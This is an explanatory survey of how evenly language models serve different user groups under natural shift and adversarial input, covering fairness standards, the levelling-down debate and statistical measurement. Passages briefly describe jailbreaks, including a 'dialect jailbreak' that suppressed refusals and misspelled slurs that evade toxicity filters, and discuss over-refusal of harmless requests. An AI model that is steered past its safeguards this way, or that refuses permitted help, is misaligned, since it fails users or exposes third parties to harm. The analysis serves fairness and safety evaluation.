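# Equal performance of language models across groups of people when inputs change or are adversarial

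## Groups, shifts and attacks: the basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their answers by repeating this step. Their users differ in language, dialect, age, schooling and purpose, and a model that answers most of them well can still answer some badly. To check for this, researchers report a measure, such as the share of correct answers, for each group as well as on average. This is called subgroup evaluation, or disaggregated evaluation. The performance gap is the difference in the measure between two groups, or between the best- and worst-served groups.

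Performance gaps between groups can grow when new people start using a model, when the same people write differently, or when someone deliberately tries to make the model fail. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call unequal performance across user groups a quality-of-service harm in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. They distinguish this harm from stereotyping and from the unfair distribution of jobs or money, but add that poor service can lead to both.

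### Training, fine-tuning and loss

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) explains to non-technical readers how developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of web text. In instruction tuning, it trains on requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people or, increasingly, other models compare answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred answers. The last two stages are forms of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

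Every stage of training uses a number, the loss, to measure how wrong the model is. In pretraining, the loss on one word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6. A training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out which way to move each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats. It usually minimises the mean loss over all examples, which is called average-loss training or, in textbooks, empirical risk minimisation.

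The mean is where group size comes in. Suppose 90% of the examples come from group A and 10% from group B. Then

mean loss = 0.9 × (average loss in A) + 0.1 × (average loss in B),

and lowering A's average loss by one unit is worth as much as lowering B's by nine. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the loss in this way and give a toy case with a single parameter *x*. The majority's loss is smallest at *x* = 0, the minority's at *x* = *c*, both losses grow with the squared distance, and the minority's term carries a small weight δ relative to the majority's. The sum is smallest at *x* = δ*c*/(1 + δ). With a 90/10 split δ is 1/9, so training stops at *c*/10, a tenth of the way towards what would suit the minority. Measured in squared distance, the minority's error is then 81 times the majority's.

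A real network has millions or billions of parameters and can often fit both groups, so the conflict in the toy case need not arise. Bachoc and colleagues found that such networks can still take longer to learn the smaller group. They cut one class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to 1% of its normal size and trained several image classifiers on the result. ResNet18, a mid-sized network, reached 90% accuracy overall, then needed almost three times as much training again to reach 90% on the rare class. ResNet101, a larger network of the same type, needed about one and a half times as much again. When they cut the class only to 80% of its normal size, the delay disappeared. Anyone who stops training once overall accuracy looks good will therefore tend to stop before the model has learned the minority group. Their experiments used photographs and census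 tables, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of any delay in a language model.

Ziems and colleagues describe web crawls that lean heavily towards English and towards people in rich, industrialised, Western countries. Developers' filters for "high-quality" pages increase this skew. A filter that uses Wikipedia as its standard mainly keeps neutral, third-person Standard American English and removes minority dialects. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite an estimate that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets.

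Training to minimize average loss can also create a minority where there was none. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) simulates a service that retrains on its current users, who are more likely to leave the worse it serves them. Two groups start at equal size. A small difference in error drives away some members of one group, so the next round of training gives that group less weight and its error rises. After 500 rounds, the data include almost no one from that group.

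Accuracy gaps can occur even when the worst-served groups supply most of the data. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian had a weapon. Accuracy was worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training separately on the worst-served groups did not shrink the gap. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records were noisier for these groups, possibly because of biased policing. If so, giving these groups more weight in training would help little.

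### Three meanings of "group"

Papers on fairness in language models use "group" for different sets of people, often without remarking on it.

**The people who use the model.** *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, uses "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the user in the conversation. It contrasts this with "third-person" fairness towards people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants. The groups of users are unusually small in one of the WILDS datasets, where each group is a single author of Amazon reviews and the model must predict the star rating from the text. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile was 53.8%.

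**The people a text is about.** Another WILDS dataset, CivilComments, holds comments on online news articles, and the task is to flag the toxic ones. It groups comments by which of eight identities they mention, including female, Muslim, Black and LGBTQ. A small language model of the time had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest accuracy on either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention any one of the identities. One harmless comment in the data reads "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?", with no indication of who wrote it. The 56.0% is therefore evidence that the classifier mishandled comments about certain people, but it doesn't show whether the classifier also did worse on comments written by them. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) made this distinction for gender,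 with separate labels for the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking.

**The people whose preferences the model is trained on.** *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, since a narrow sample is a risk in both. Some samples have been very narrow. According to Ziems and colleagues, 89.1% of the annotators behind the volunteer project OpenAssistant identified as male, with a median age of 26, and Peking University built one safety dataset with 28 annotators. It is often hard to tell how narrow the samples are for commercial models. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found little on how developers choose annotators or how annotators' backgrounds affect the data. The Community Alignment dataset was a deliberate attempt to include a broader range of people. *Cultivating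 Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked its answers by their own opinion. Questions in preference data may have no correct answer, and the worst-served group is the one whose preferences the model matches least.

These sets of people only partly overlap. An annotator in Brazil may never use the finished model, and a patient whose doctor uses it to write clinical notes is neither a user nor an annotator. A result about one set is at best weak evidence about another, so each set needs to be tested separately.

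Results for users also depend on how the prompt conveys which group they belong to. Haq and Saldías gave two open-weight models the same tasks, with the user's identity either stated ("I'm Black Male") or implied by wording the instruction in a dialect such as African American Vernacular English. For Black users, stating the identity raised the models' refusal rate, while the dialect wording reduced it to almost zero. The dialect prompts were synthetic, so this is evidence about dialect cues more than about how native speakers fare. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that explicitly telling a model which dialect a tweet was in made its bias stronger, contrary to what its authors expected from earlier work.

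### What can change after training

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. When studying how a shift affects different groups, it helps to identify what has changed.

Koh and colleagues write the training data as a mixture, Σ *q*ᵍ*P*ᵍ, where *P*ᵍ is the distribution of data from group *g* and *q*ᵍ is the group's share. They call it subpopulation shift when the shares change but each *P*ᵍ stays the same. For example, a company that launches its English-language assistant in Singapore gets more Singaporean users, but they may write just as Singaporean users did before. In the extreme case, the group was absent from the training data, and the model can rely only on what it learned from other groups.

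The inputs within a group can change while the right answer to any given input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, the same people may start sending longer requests, using more slang, or asking about a new subject. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions a classic remedy, weighting each training example by how common it is in use divided by how common it was in training. This can only help if the training data included examples of the new kind.

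Concept shift is a change in the right answer to the same input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with the word for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a correct translation in one region is wrong in another. Racial slurs are a harsher example from toxicity detection, since the same word can be an insult from one speaker and a greeting from another. If two groups need different answers to identical words, a model that cannot tell the groups apart will give at least one of them wrong answers. Sometimes this is easy to fix by adding the context to the input, which, as *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) points out, turns a change in the right answer into a change in the input. For example, "Which number do I call for an ambulance?" has a single right answer only once the user names the country.

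Papers use "label shift" to mean different things. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), it means that some answers become more common overall, as when a larger share of comments is toxic. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses it for what most others call concept shift.

Changes of this sort happen all the time unintentionally. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared real English-language requests sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Their main measure, MAUVE, is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike and close to 0 when they are very different. Random samples of the requests scored 0.96 against each other. Earlier and later requests scored 0.54 on average, and requests from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05. Different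 groups of users scored 0.61, but these groups were defined by how early people had started using the service and how heavily they used it, so the score does not directly measure differences by race, age or schooling.

### Natural shift and adversarial input

All of this is natural shift, in which the mix of inputs changes without anyone intending it. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen in order to make the model fail. The attacker may be the user, such as someone who rewords a request for dangerous instructions until a chatbot complies. It may also be a third party, such as someone who misspells a slur to get it past a toxicity filter, harming whoever the comment insults.

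The wording alone does not show whether an input is natural or an attack. Haq and Saldías call the drop in refusals they saw a "dialect jailbreak", where a jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safety training. But a Singaporean who writes in Singlish out of habit is sending natural input, while someone who switches to Singlish because the model then refuses less is attacking it.

Natural shift and attacks call for different measurements. A researcher can estimate accuracy under natural shift by counting the errors in a sample of what people really send. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model still handles correctly after the attacker has tried every change within reach. That share depends on the attacker's skill, time and permitted changes, so it means little without a description of the attack.

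### A worked example

Suppose a model's users fall into two groups. Group A is 90% of users and gets correct answers 95% of the time. Group B is the other 10% and gets correct answers 75% of the time. The average accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93%. The worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy of any group, is 75%. Now suppose either that group B grows until the groups are equal in size, or that the groups keep their sizes and an attack lowers A's accuracy to 90% and B's to 45%.

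| | Share of users (A / B) | Accuracy (A / B) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% / 10% | 95% / 75% | 93% | 75% | 20 points |
| Groups become equal in size | 50% / 50% | 95% / 75% | 85% | 75% | 20 points |
| Attack | 90% / 10% | 90% / 45% | 85.5% | 45% | 45 points |

The average falls from 93% to about 85% in both cases, and someone who looks only at the average might even think the attack is the milder of the two.

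When the groups become equal in size, the model serves nobody worse than before. If *b* is B's share of users, average accuracy is 95 − 20*b* percent, which falls from 95% when B has no users to a minimum of 75% when B includes everyone. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that the worst average loss over every possible mix of groups equals the loss of the worst-served group. This is largely why researchers report worst-group accuracy, and why group DRO, a training method covered later, targets the group with the highest loss. Yang and colleagues also warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone, because they found that improving it can worsen other measures, such as precision (how often the model is right when it gives a particular answer).

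The rule holds only while accuracy within each group stays the same, and the attack changes that accuracy. Members of group B used to get wrong answers a quarter of the time and now get them more than half the time, so the 75% floor from the earlier test no longer holds.

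## What would count as equitable performance

A model that answers group A's questions correctly 95% of the time and group B's 75% of the time performs unequally. Whether that is inequitable depends on the standard. Researchers use at least four standards, and the best model under one may not be the best under another. In the definitions below, *a*ᵍ is the model's accuracy on group *g*, and the group's ceiling, *c*ᵍ, is the highest accuracy any available model could reach on that group, ignoring accuracy on the others. Maxima and minima are over the groups.

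| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal performance | *a*ᵍ is the same for every group or, failing that, max *a*ᵍ − min *a*ᵍ is as small as possible |
| Maximin | min *a*ᵍ is as large as possible |
| Floor | *a*ᵍ ≥ *t* for every group, for some fixed *t* |
| Minimax regret | max (*c*ᵍ − *a*ᵍ) is as small as possible |

Papers that count errors instead of correct answers call maximin "minimax" because it minimises the largest error. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) studies this rule alongside a version of the floor that caps every group's error and minimises overall error under that cap. Loosening the cap slightly can reduce overall error a lot, which is a practical reason to prefer a floor to strict maximin. The regret standard follows *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022), which defines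 regret as a model's loss minus the lowest loss that any model of the same class could achieve on the same data.

### The four standards on the 90/10 example

Suppose A is still 90% of users and the developer has two alternatives to the current model. The first is to retrain it, which would give 90% for A and 78% for B. The second is to add errors to A's answers until A scores 75%, matching B's current score. This degraded model is a useful test of the standards, though nobody would choose it on purpose. Suppose also that a specialist model for either group could reach 97% on that group, but would do too badly on the other group to be a candidate. In the last column of the table, B's ceiling is 80% instead.

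| Model | Accuracy (A / B) | Average | Gap | Worst group | Largest shortfall, ceilings 97 / 97 | Largest shortfall, ceilings 97 / 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 95% / 75% | 93% | 20 | 75% | 22 | 5 |
| Retrained | 90% / 78% | 88.8% | 12 | 78% | 19 | 7 |
| Degraded | 75% / 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% | 22 | 22 |

The degraded model is best on equal performance, and the retrained model is best on maximin. If every ceiling is the same value *c*, the retrained model is also best on regret, because the largest shortfall is *c* minus the lowest accuracy, so maximin and regret always rank models the same way. Which models pass the floor depends on where it is set. All three pass at 75%, only the retrained one passes at 78%, and none passes at 80%.

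Now suppose that some of B's questions are unanswerable, perhaps because they leave out a necessary fact and the test counts "I don't know" as wrong. B's ceiling falls to 80% while A's stays at 97%. The current model is then 2 points below the ceiling for A and 5 below for B, while the retrained model is 7 below for A and 2 below for B. By regret, the current model is now better, but by maximin, the retrained model still is. No model can meet a floor above 80% for both groups. Equal performance is the worst criterion here, because it would limit A to at most 80%, 17 points below its ceiling.

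Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will generally score differently across groups. The next section discusses the problem this creates for measurement.

Agarwal and Zhang show how maximin can go wrong when one group is harder to predict. One source of numbers always produces 0.1, and the other is a coin toss that produces 0 or 1. A model must use a single guess for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error. Guessing 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.04 on the constant and 0.29 on the coin. Guessing 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Judged by the worst loss, 0.6 is better. But regret favours 0.3, because switching to 0.6 lowers the loss on the coin by only 0.03 and raises the loss on the constant by 0.21.

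Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where choosing by regret selects the worse model. The first model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups. The second has a loss slightly above 0.5 on the first group and only 0.4 on the second. Most people would choose the second model. Choosing by regret rules it out because a specialist model could achieve zero loss on the first group, so the slight increase there raises the largest shortfall, and the second group's large gain doesn't affect the comparison.

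A low ceiling may result from unfair treatment. If biased policing did add noise to New York's stop records, as Koh and colleagues suspected, a developer who measures regret on them could report that the model is close to the best possible for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, when the problem is in the records. Ceilings also depend on what developers have tried. If nobody has collected much text in a dialect, the best available model for its speakers may fall far short of what more data would allow. Regret is therefore most convincing when there is independent reason to think the questions are hard, such as experts failing on them too.

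*What is Fair?* (2019) measures each group's regret, which is its shortfall from its own best score. Among models that cannot be improved for one group without harming another, it selects the one whose shortfalls are most similar across groups. Without the restriction to such models, a developer could equalise the shortfalls by making the smaller one bigger.

### The levelling-down objection

The degraded model is an example of levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell observed that methods for enforcing fairness often do this. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) illustrates their point with cancer detection, where naively forcing equal detection rates often means missing more cancers in some groups than before.

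Levelling down can happen without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a model with a penalty on the difference between two groups' losses, raising the lower loss reduces the penalty just as well as lowering the higher one, and may be much easier. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found an example in a system Meta had introduced under a legal settlement to even out who saw advertisements for opportunities such as jobs. The system improved the settlement's fairness measures but also raised advertisers' costs, which reduced how much people saw these advertisements.

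The objection is older than machine learning. The philosopher Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, aimed it at people who think inequality is bad in itself, whatever its effects. Step by step, it runs:

1. It is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others.
2. If so, removing inequality makes things better in at least one respect, however it happens.
3. Levelling down removes inequality.
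4. So levelling down makes things better in at least one respect.
5. But levelling down benefits nobody, and a change that benefits nobody is not better in any respect.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so we should give up step 1.

In Parfit's starkest example, someone who applies step 1 to natural differences between people must accept that blinding the sighted would make things better in one way, even if it didn't help the blind.

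Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several, so the degraded model is better in being more equal but worse overall because the harm to A outweighs that gain. Parfit thinks this misses the point, because the objection is that levelling down is not good in any way, even one that other values outweigh. Parfit (2012) adds that we should reject a moral theory if it implausibly implies that certain facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are right. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that the objection limits the egalitarian reply even on its own terms, because on one way of measuring how bad inequality is, the objection leaves inequality with only minimal weight in the overall judgement.

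Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, disputes step 5 instead. Temkin traces its appeal to the idea that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone, and offers counterexamples to that idea. If wicked people come to flourish as much as saints, nobody is worse off, yet many of us think the outcome is worse in one respect because the wicked don't deserve to flourish. Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind would be better in one respect than a world where only some people are, but would not blind anyone, because other things matter too.

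Another way out is what Parfit calls the deontic view, which gives up step 1 but still objects to inequality. It objects to how someone has treated people, so equality need not be good in itself. Someone who holds this view can say that we have reason to remove inequality only when doing so helps the worse off. The view suits language models fairly well, because developers choose the training data and decide when to stop training, so they bear some responsibility for the gap.

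A pluralist egalitarian and a deontic egalitarian could therefore both reject the degraded model. They disagree about whether its zero gap has any value, which matters when a small loss for A would greatly reduce the gap without helping B. But in some settings, lowering A's score does help B. If A and B are students competing for the same university places, A's better tutoring puts B at a disadvantage. Parfit's objection doesn't apply to such cases, because B benefits.

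Developers can pursue equality without levelling down by also setting a baseline for each group that its performance must not fall below. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a combination of this kind. In the 90/10 example, with today's scores as the baseline, the developer could reach equality only by raising B to 95%. In the variant, this is impossible because B's ceiling is 80%. The baseline also rules out the retrained model, because A would lose 5 points. It therefore protects A's present advantage even when giving up some of it would help B.

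Switching to a threshold-based measure is not enough. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that some such measures require the same share of each group to be above the threshold, and that a developer can meet this requirement by lowering the share in every group. A true floor sets a minimum for each group separately.

### What maximin can cost everyone else

Maximin, which minimizes the highest error rate of any group, avoids the most serious part of the objection. If a model gives every group an error rate of 25%, a maximin model's highest error rate cannot be above 25%, because the equal model was an option. Diana and colleagues therefore conclude that the maximin model is at least as good for every group as the equal one. They give the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm, where most families in the data may be disadvantaged. Raising the error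 rate for some of these families without helping the others would not redistribute any benefit from richer families to poorer ones.

But plain maximin compares models only by their scores for the worst-served group. The current and degraded models both score 75% for that group, so maximin would rank them equally if retraining were not an option. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst group, then the third-worst, and so on. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) instead limits the choice to models that cannot be improved for one group without harming another, which it describes as avoiding unnecessary harm. Either rule favours the current model over the degraded one.

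Neither rule limits how much the other groups can lose when the worst-served group gains. Suppose 900 users in A and 100 in B each ask one question. After a switch from the current model to the retrained one, A would get 45 fewer correct answers and B would get 3 more. If another model scored 79% for both groups, maximin would rank it above the retrained model, although A would get 99 fewer correct answers than with the retrained model and B only one more.

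Parfit's alternative to equality, the Priority View, is less extreme. On this view, benefits matter more the worse off the people who receive them are. How people compare with others doesn't matter in itself, so levelling down is in no way an improvement. Applied to accuracy, it means maximising

Σ *q*ᵍ*u*(*a*ᵍ),

where *q*ᵍ is the group's share of users and *u* is a function that rises more slowly as accuracy increases. If *u* is a straight line, this is the ordinary average. The more sharply *u* bends, the closer the result gets to maximin. To justify the retrained model, a correct answer for B would have to count more than 15 times as much as one for A. Parfit doesn't say how much extra weight the worse off should get, and thinks we have to use our judgement. Temkin points out that believers in the Priority View also judge outcomes by more than how much people benefit, so they are not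 well placed to use step 5 against egalitarians.

Applying Parfit's argument to model accuracy raises a more practical problem. His argument is about how well people's lives go, and the worst-served group may not be badly off. Group B could be tax lawyers who ask unusually hard questions. Taking 45 correct answers from everyone else to give the lawyers 3 more would be hard to defend, but it would be easier if B's users were asking about medicines and had no doctor to call. Maximin is most plausible when the worst-served people already have few alternatives.

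### Extending the standards to shifted and attacked inputs

All of this has assumed that the inputs stay fixed. To extend the standards, let *S*ᵍ be the set of allowed changes for group *g*. These might include spelling mistakes, dialect wording, new topics or an attacker's edits, and the set always includes leaving the input alone. The group's performance is then

*r*ᵍ = the lowest accuracy on group *g* over all the changes in *S*ᵍ.

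For a natural shift, one change applies to the whole group, so we compute the group's accuracy under each change and take the lowest. An attacker can choose a different change for each input, which can push accuracy lower. Suppose a model answers all the original questions correctly, and each of two rewordings makes it fail on a different 10% of them. Its accuracy is 90% if everyone uses the same rewording, but 80% if an attacker can choose the rewording for each question.

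Equal performance, maximin and the floor then use *r*ᵍ in place of *a*ᵍ. Under the attack in the earlier worked example, *r*ᵍ is 90% for A and 45% for B. Suppose a rival model scores 92% for A and 72% for B on ordinary inputs, and 86% and 62% under the same attack. By maximin, the current model is better on ordinary inputs (75% against 72% for the worse-off group), but the rival is better once the set includes the attack (62% against 45%).

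A change to the input may lower the best achievable accuracy, or ceiling, as well as the model's score. If someone garbles a question so badly that nobody could answer it, the failure shouldn't count against the model. The shortfall for each group and change should therefore be the ceiling under that change minus the model's accuracy under it, and the regret standard uses the largest shortfall. Agarwal and Zhang define regret over a family of shifts in this way.

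### Choosing the allowed changes

A simple way to define *S*ᵍ is to allow the same number of altered words for everyone, but the same number can affect groups very differently. Two altered words are half of a four-word message and a twentieth of a forty-word one, so the rule is harsher on people who write briefly. The effect also varies by language. The Turkish word *evlerinizden* means "from your houses", so replacing one word in Turkish can change as much as replacing three in English.

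Changes also differ in how likely they are. Suppose a two-word change makes the model fail on an extra 20% of questions in either group. The groups would appear equally well protected in a worst-case test. But if the change appears in 1% of group A's messages and 30% of group B's, because it is part of B's dialect, it lowers accuracy in ordinary use by 0.2 percentage points for A and 6 points for B.

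The same error can harm some people more than others. A wrong answer about a medicine's dose is less dangerous for a nurse, who is likely to notice it, than for someone who is new to the drug and reads the language poorly. Counts of altered words, or even of wrong answers, don't measure this difference in harm.

One alternative is to base each group's set on how its members actually write, for example by including the wordings that cover 95% of their requests. This would properly represent B's dialect in the test. But it requires good samples from every group, and the people whom a model serves badly may have stopped using it, as in the simulated service that lost almost all of one group. It is also less useful for measuring attacks, because attackers look for unusual wordings on purpose. For attacks, it makes more sense to include every change someone could make to each group's inputs with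 the same time and money. If attacks on one group take less time or money, that group's set will be larger, and its lower score will reflect a real difference in risk.

Choosing the set of allowed changes involves a judgement about whose difficulties count. If the set covers only the mistakes typical of group A's writing, group B's ordinary language goes untested. If it covers changes that almost nobody makes, maximin may guard against those changes by giving up accuracy that people need. A claim that a model is equally robust for two groups should therefore state which changes were allowed for each group and why.

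### Why an assistant needs at least two measures

Accuracy is also too narrow a measure for a chatbot, which has to decide whether to help at all. It can err by declining a harmless request, which is called over-refusal, or by complying with a harmful one. A standard that measures only one of these errors is easy to satisfy, because a model can avoid harmful compliance for every group by refusing everything, or avoid over-refusal by refusing nothing.

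Classifiers have the same problem. Diana and colleagues note that a model can achieve a false positive rate of zero for every group by always predicting "negative". *Resource-constrained Fairness* raises the problem for floors, since selecting everyone would avoid all harm if the only harm is not being selected.

A single overall refusal rate doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each group sends 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones:

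| | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 of 900 | 95 of 100 | 10% |
| Group B | 60 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 10% |

The overall refusal rates are identical, but B gets more unnecessary refusals, and the model complies with most of B's harmful requests. Haq and Saldías's finding that dialect wording almost eliminated refusals for Black users is ambiguous in the same way, because fewer refusals help people with harmless questions but hurt anyone who would suffer from a harmful answer.

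The two errors also tend to hurt different people. Over-refusal hurts the user, such as a carer who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous and gets only a refusal. Compliance with a harmful request may also hurt the user, as with self-harm, but the victim is often someone else. If a model refuses to write scam messages in English but writes them in Yoruba, the people at risk are mostly Yoruba speakers who never used the model. Grouping harmful requests by language can therefore show which communities lack protection, even if the requests come from outsiders.

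Averaging the two measures into one score is therefore risky, because more help for some people could offset less protection for others. A developer could instead set a floor on each measure for every group, such as helping with at least 95% of harmless requests and refusing at least 90% of harmful ones, both measured over the group's set of allowed changes. In the table above, A would meet both floors and B would meet neither. Choosing the floors is still a moral decision, because a developer may be able to meet a stricter floor on refusals only by refusing more harmless requests.

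## Measuring performance group by group

The examples so far gave each group's accuracy, but in practice researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of test questions. The error in that estimate can be larger than the gap between groups. A subgroup evaluation has four steps: choosing the groups, the measure and the test data; scoring the model's answers; estimating each group's result and its uncertainty; and interpreting any gap.

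### Choosing the groups, the measure and the data

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) points out that early design choices affect an evaluation's results, and asks evaluators to record those choices and their reasons for them. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot answers medical questions equally well in two languages. It could translate one set of exam questions so that both groups get the same content, but this would miss what speakers of each language actually ask. It could collect real questions instead, but one group's questions may be harder.

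Dividing people into finer groups can reveal problems that broad groups hide, but the number of groups grows quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) describes covering every such intersection as infeasible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers at least report each group's sample size, and whether people stated their own group or someone inferred or invented it.

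### How many examples a group needs

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and a 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times as large. For 75% on 100 questions, the standard error is 4.3 points and the margin is 8.5 points either way, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 66.5% to 83.5%.

This problem is worst for small groups. In the 90/10 example, a random sample of 1,000 users would include about 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The margin of error would be 1.4 points for A and 8.5 for B. Sampling 500 users from each group instead would give margins of 1.9 and 3.8 points, and the researcher could still estimate the overall average by weighting the two scores 90/10.

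A gap is less certain than either of the scores behind it, because it contains the errors of both. If one group scores 80% and another 75%, with 100 questions each, the gap is 5 points with a margin of 11.6. To detect a true gap of this size reliably, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 questions.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A gap half as large, 80% versus 77.5%, would need about 4,200 questions per group. Even detecting a 5-point gap in each of the 40 combinations above would take more than 43,000 questions, and each one costs money to ask and mark.

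Comparing many groups can also make a model look unequal by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% for all of 20 groups, and a researcher tests it on 100 questions per group. On average, the lowest group will score about 72.5% and the highest about 87%, a gap of nearly 15 points.

The researcher can guard against false alarms by requiring stronger evidence. Allowing each of the 20 groups a 0.25% risk of a false alarm keeps the risk of any false alarm at about 5%. A group would then have to score below about 68% to count as worse than 80%, so the researcher would miss many real gaps. The researcher can also test the lowest-scoring group again on new questions. If its low score was luck, the new score should be close to 80%.

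Statisticians also have ways to make small samples more informative. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, borrow one from survey research. They estimate each group's score as

γ × (the group's own score) + (1 − γ) × (the score predicted from all the groups), with γ = σ²/(σ² + *d*).

Here σ² measures how much true scores vary between groups beyond what the prediction explains, and *d* is the squared standard error of the group's own score. Suppose a group scores 72.5%, but the prediction based on the other groups is 80%. If σ and the standard error are both 4 points, γ is one half and the estimate is about 76%. With more questions, *d* shrinks and the group's own score gets more weight.

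Kawano and colleagues tested this method on a benchmark and on people's ratings of an AI system's work, with every outcome available for checking in both cases. It gave more accurate estimates than using each category's data alone, but it reduces noise by accepting some bias. If the model serves one small group much worse than the rest, smoothing will pull that group's score towards the others and make the problem look milder. An evaluator looking for badly served people should therefore publish the unsmoothed score as well.

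Collecting more data does not fix a skewed sample. Kawano and colleagues showed this with PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' responses from 1 to 100. They sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The error in the average rating did not go away as they added labels, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. A similar error can occur when a company mainly reviews conversations that led to complaints. If one group complains more readily, the model will appear to serve that group worse.

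### When the judge makes the mistakes

A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended answers need a reader, and that reader is now often another language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how the judge's mistakes change the score. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, *q*₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *q*₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. On average,

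measured score = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time in each of two languages. The judge accepts 5% of wrong answers in both, but it accepts 98% of correct answers in the first language and only 90% in the second. The measured scores are 0.98 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 79.4% and 0.90 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 73%, a gap of 6.4 points caused entirely by the judge's errors.

A judge that is equally unreliable in both languages causes the opposite problem by making a real gap look smaller. If the chatbot's true scores were 95% and 75%, and the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones in each language, the measured gap would be 17 percentage points instead of 20.

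To correct the score, an evaluator can have people mark a sample of answers, estimate the judge's error rates from it, and solve the equation for θ:

θ = (measured score + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The judge's error rates have to be measured separately for each language. An evaluator who pools the two languages will conclude that the judge accepts 94% of correct answers in both, and correcting the scores with that figure will slightly widen the false gap.

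| | First language | Second language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Measured by the judge | 79.4% | 73% | 6.4 points |
| Corrected with each language's error rates | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 83.6% | 76.4% | 7.2 points |

The human-marked sample also adds uncertainty to the corrected score. Suppose people mark 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in each language. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use would give the corrected scores margins of about 2.5 and 5.6 points, even if the judge had marked millions of answers. The margin on the gap between the scores would be about 6 points, so the evaluator still couldn't rule out a modest difference in either direction.

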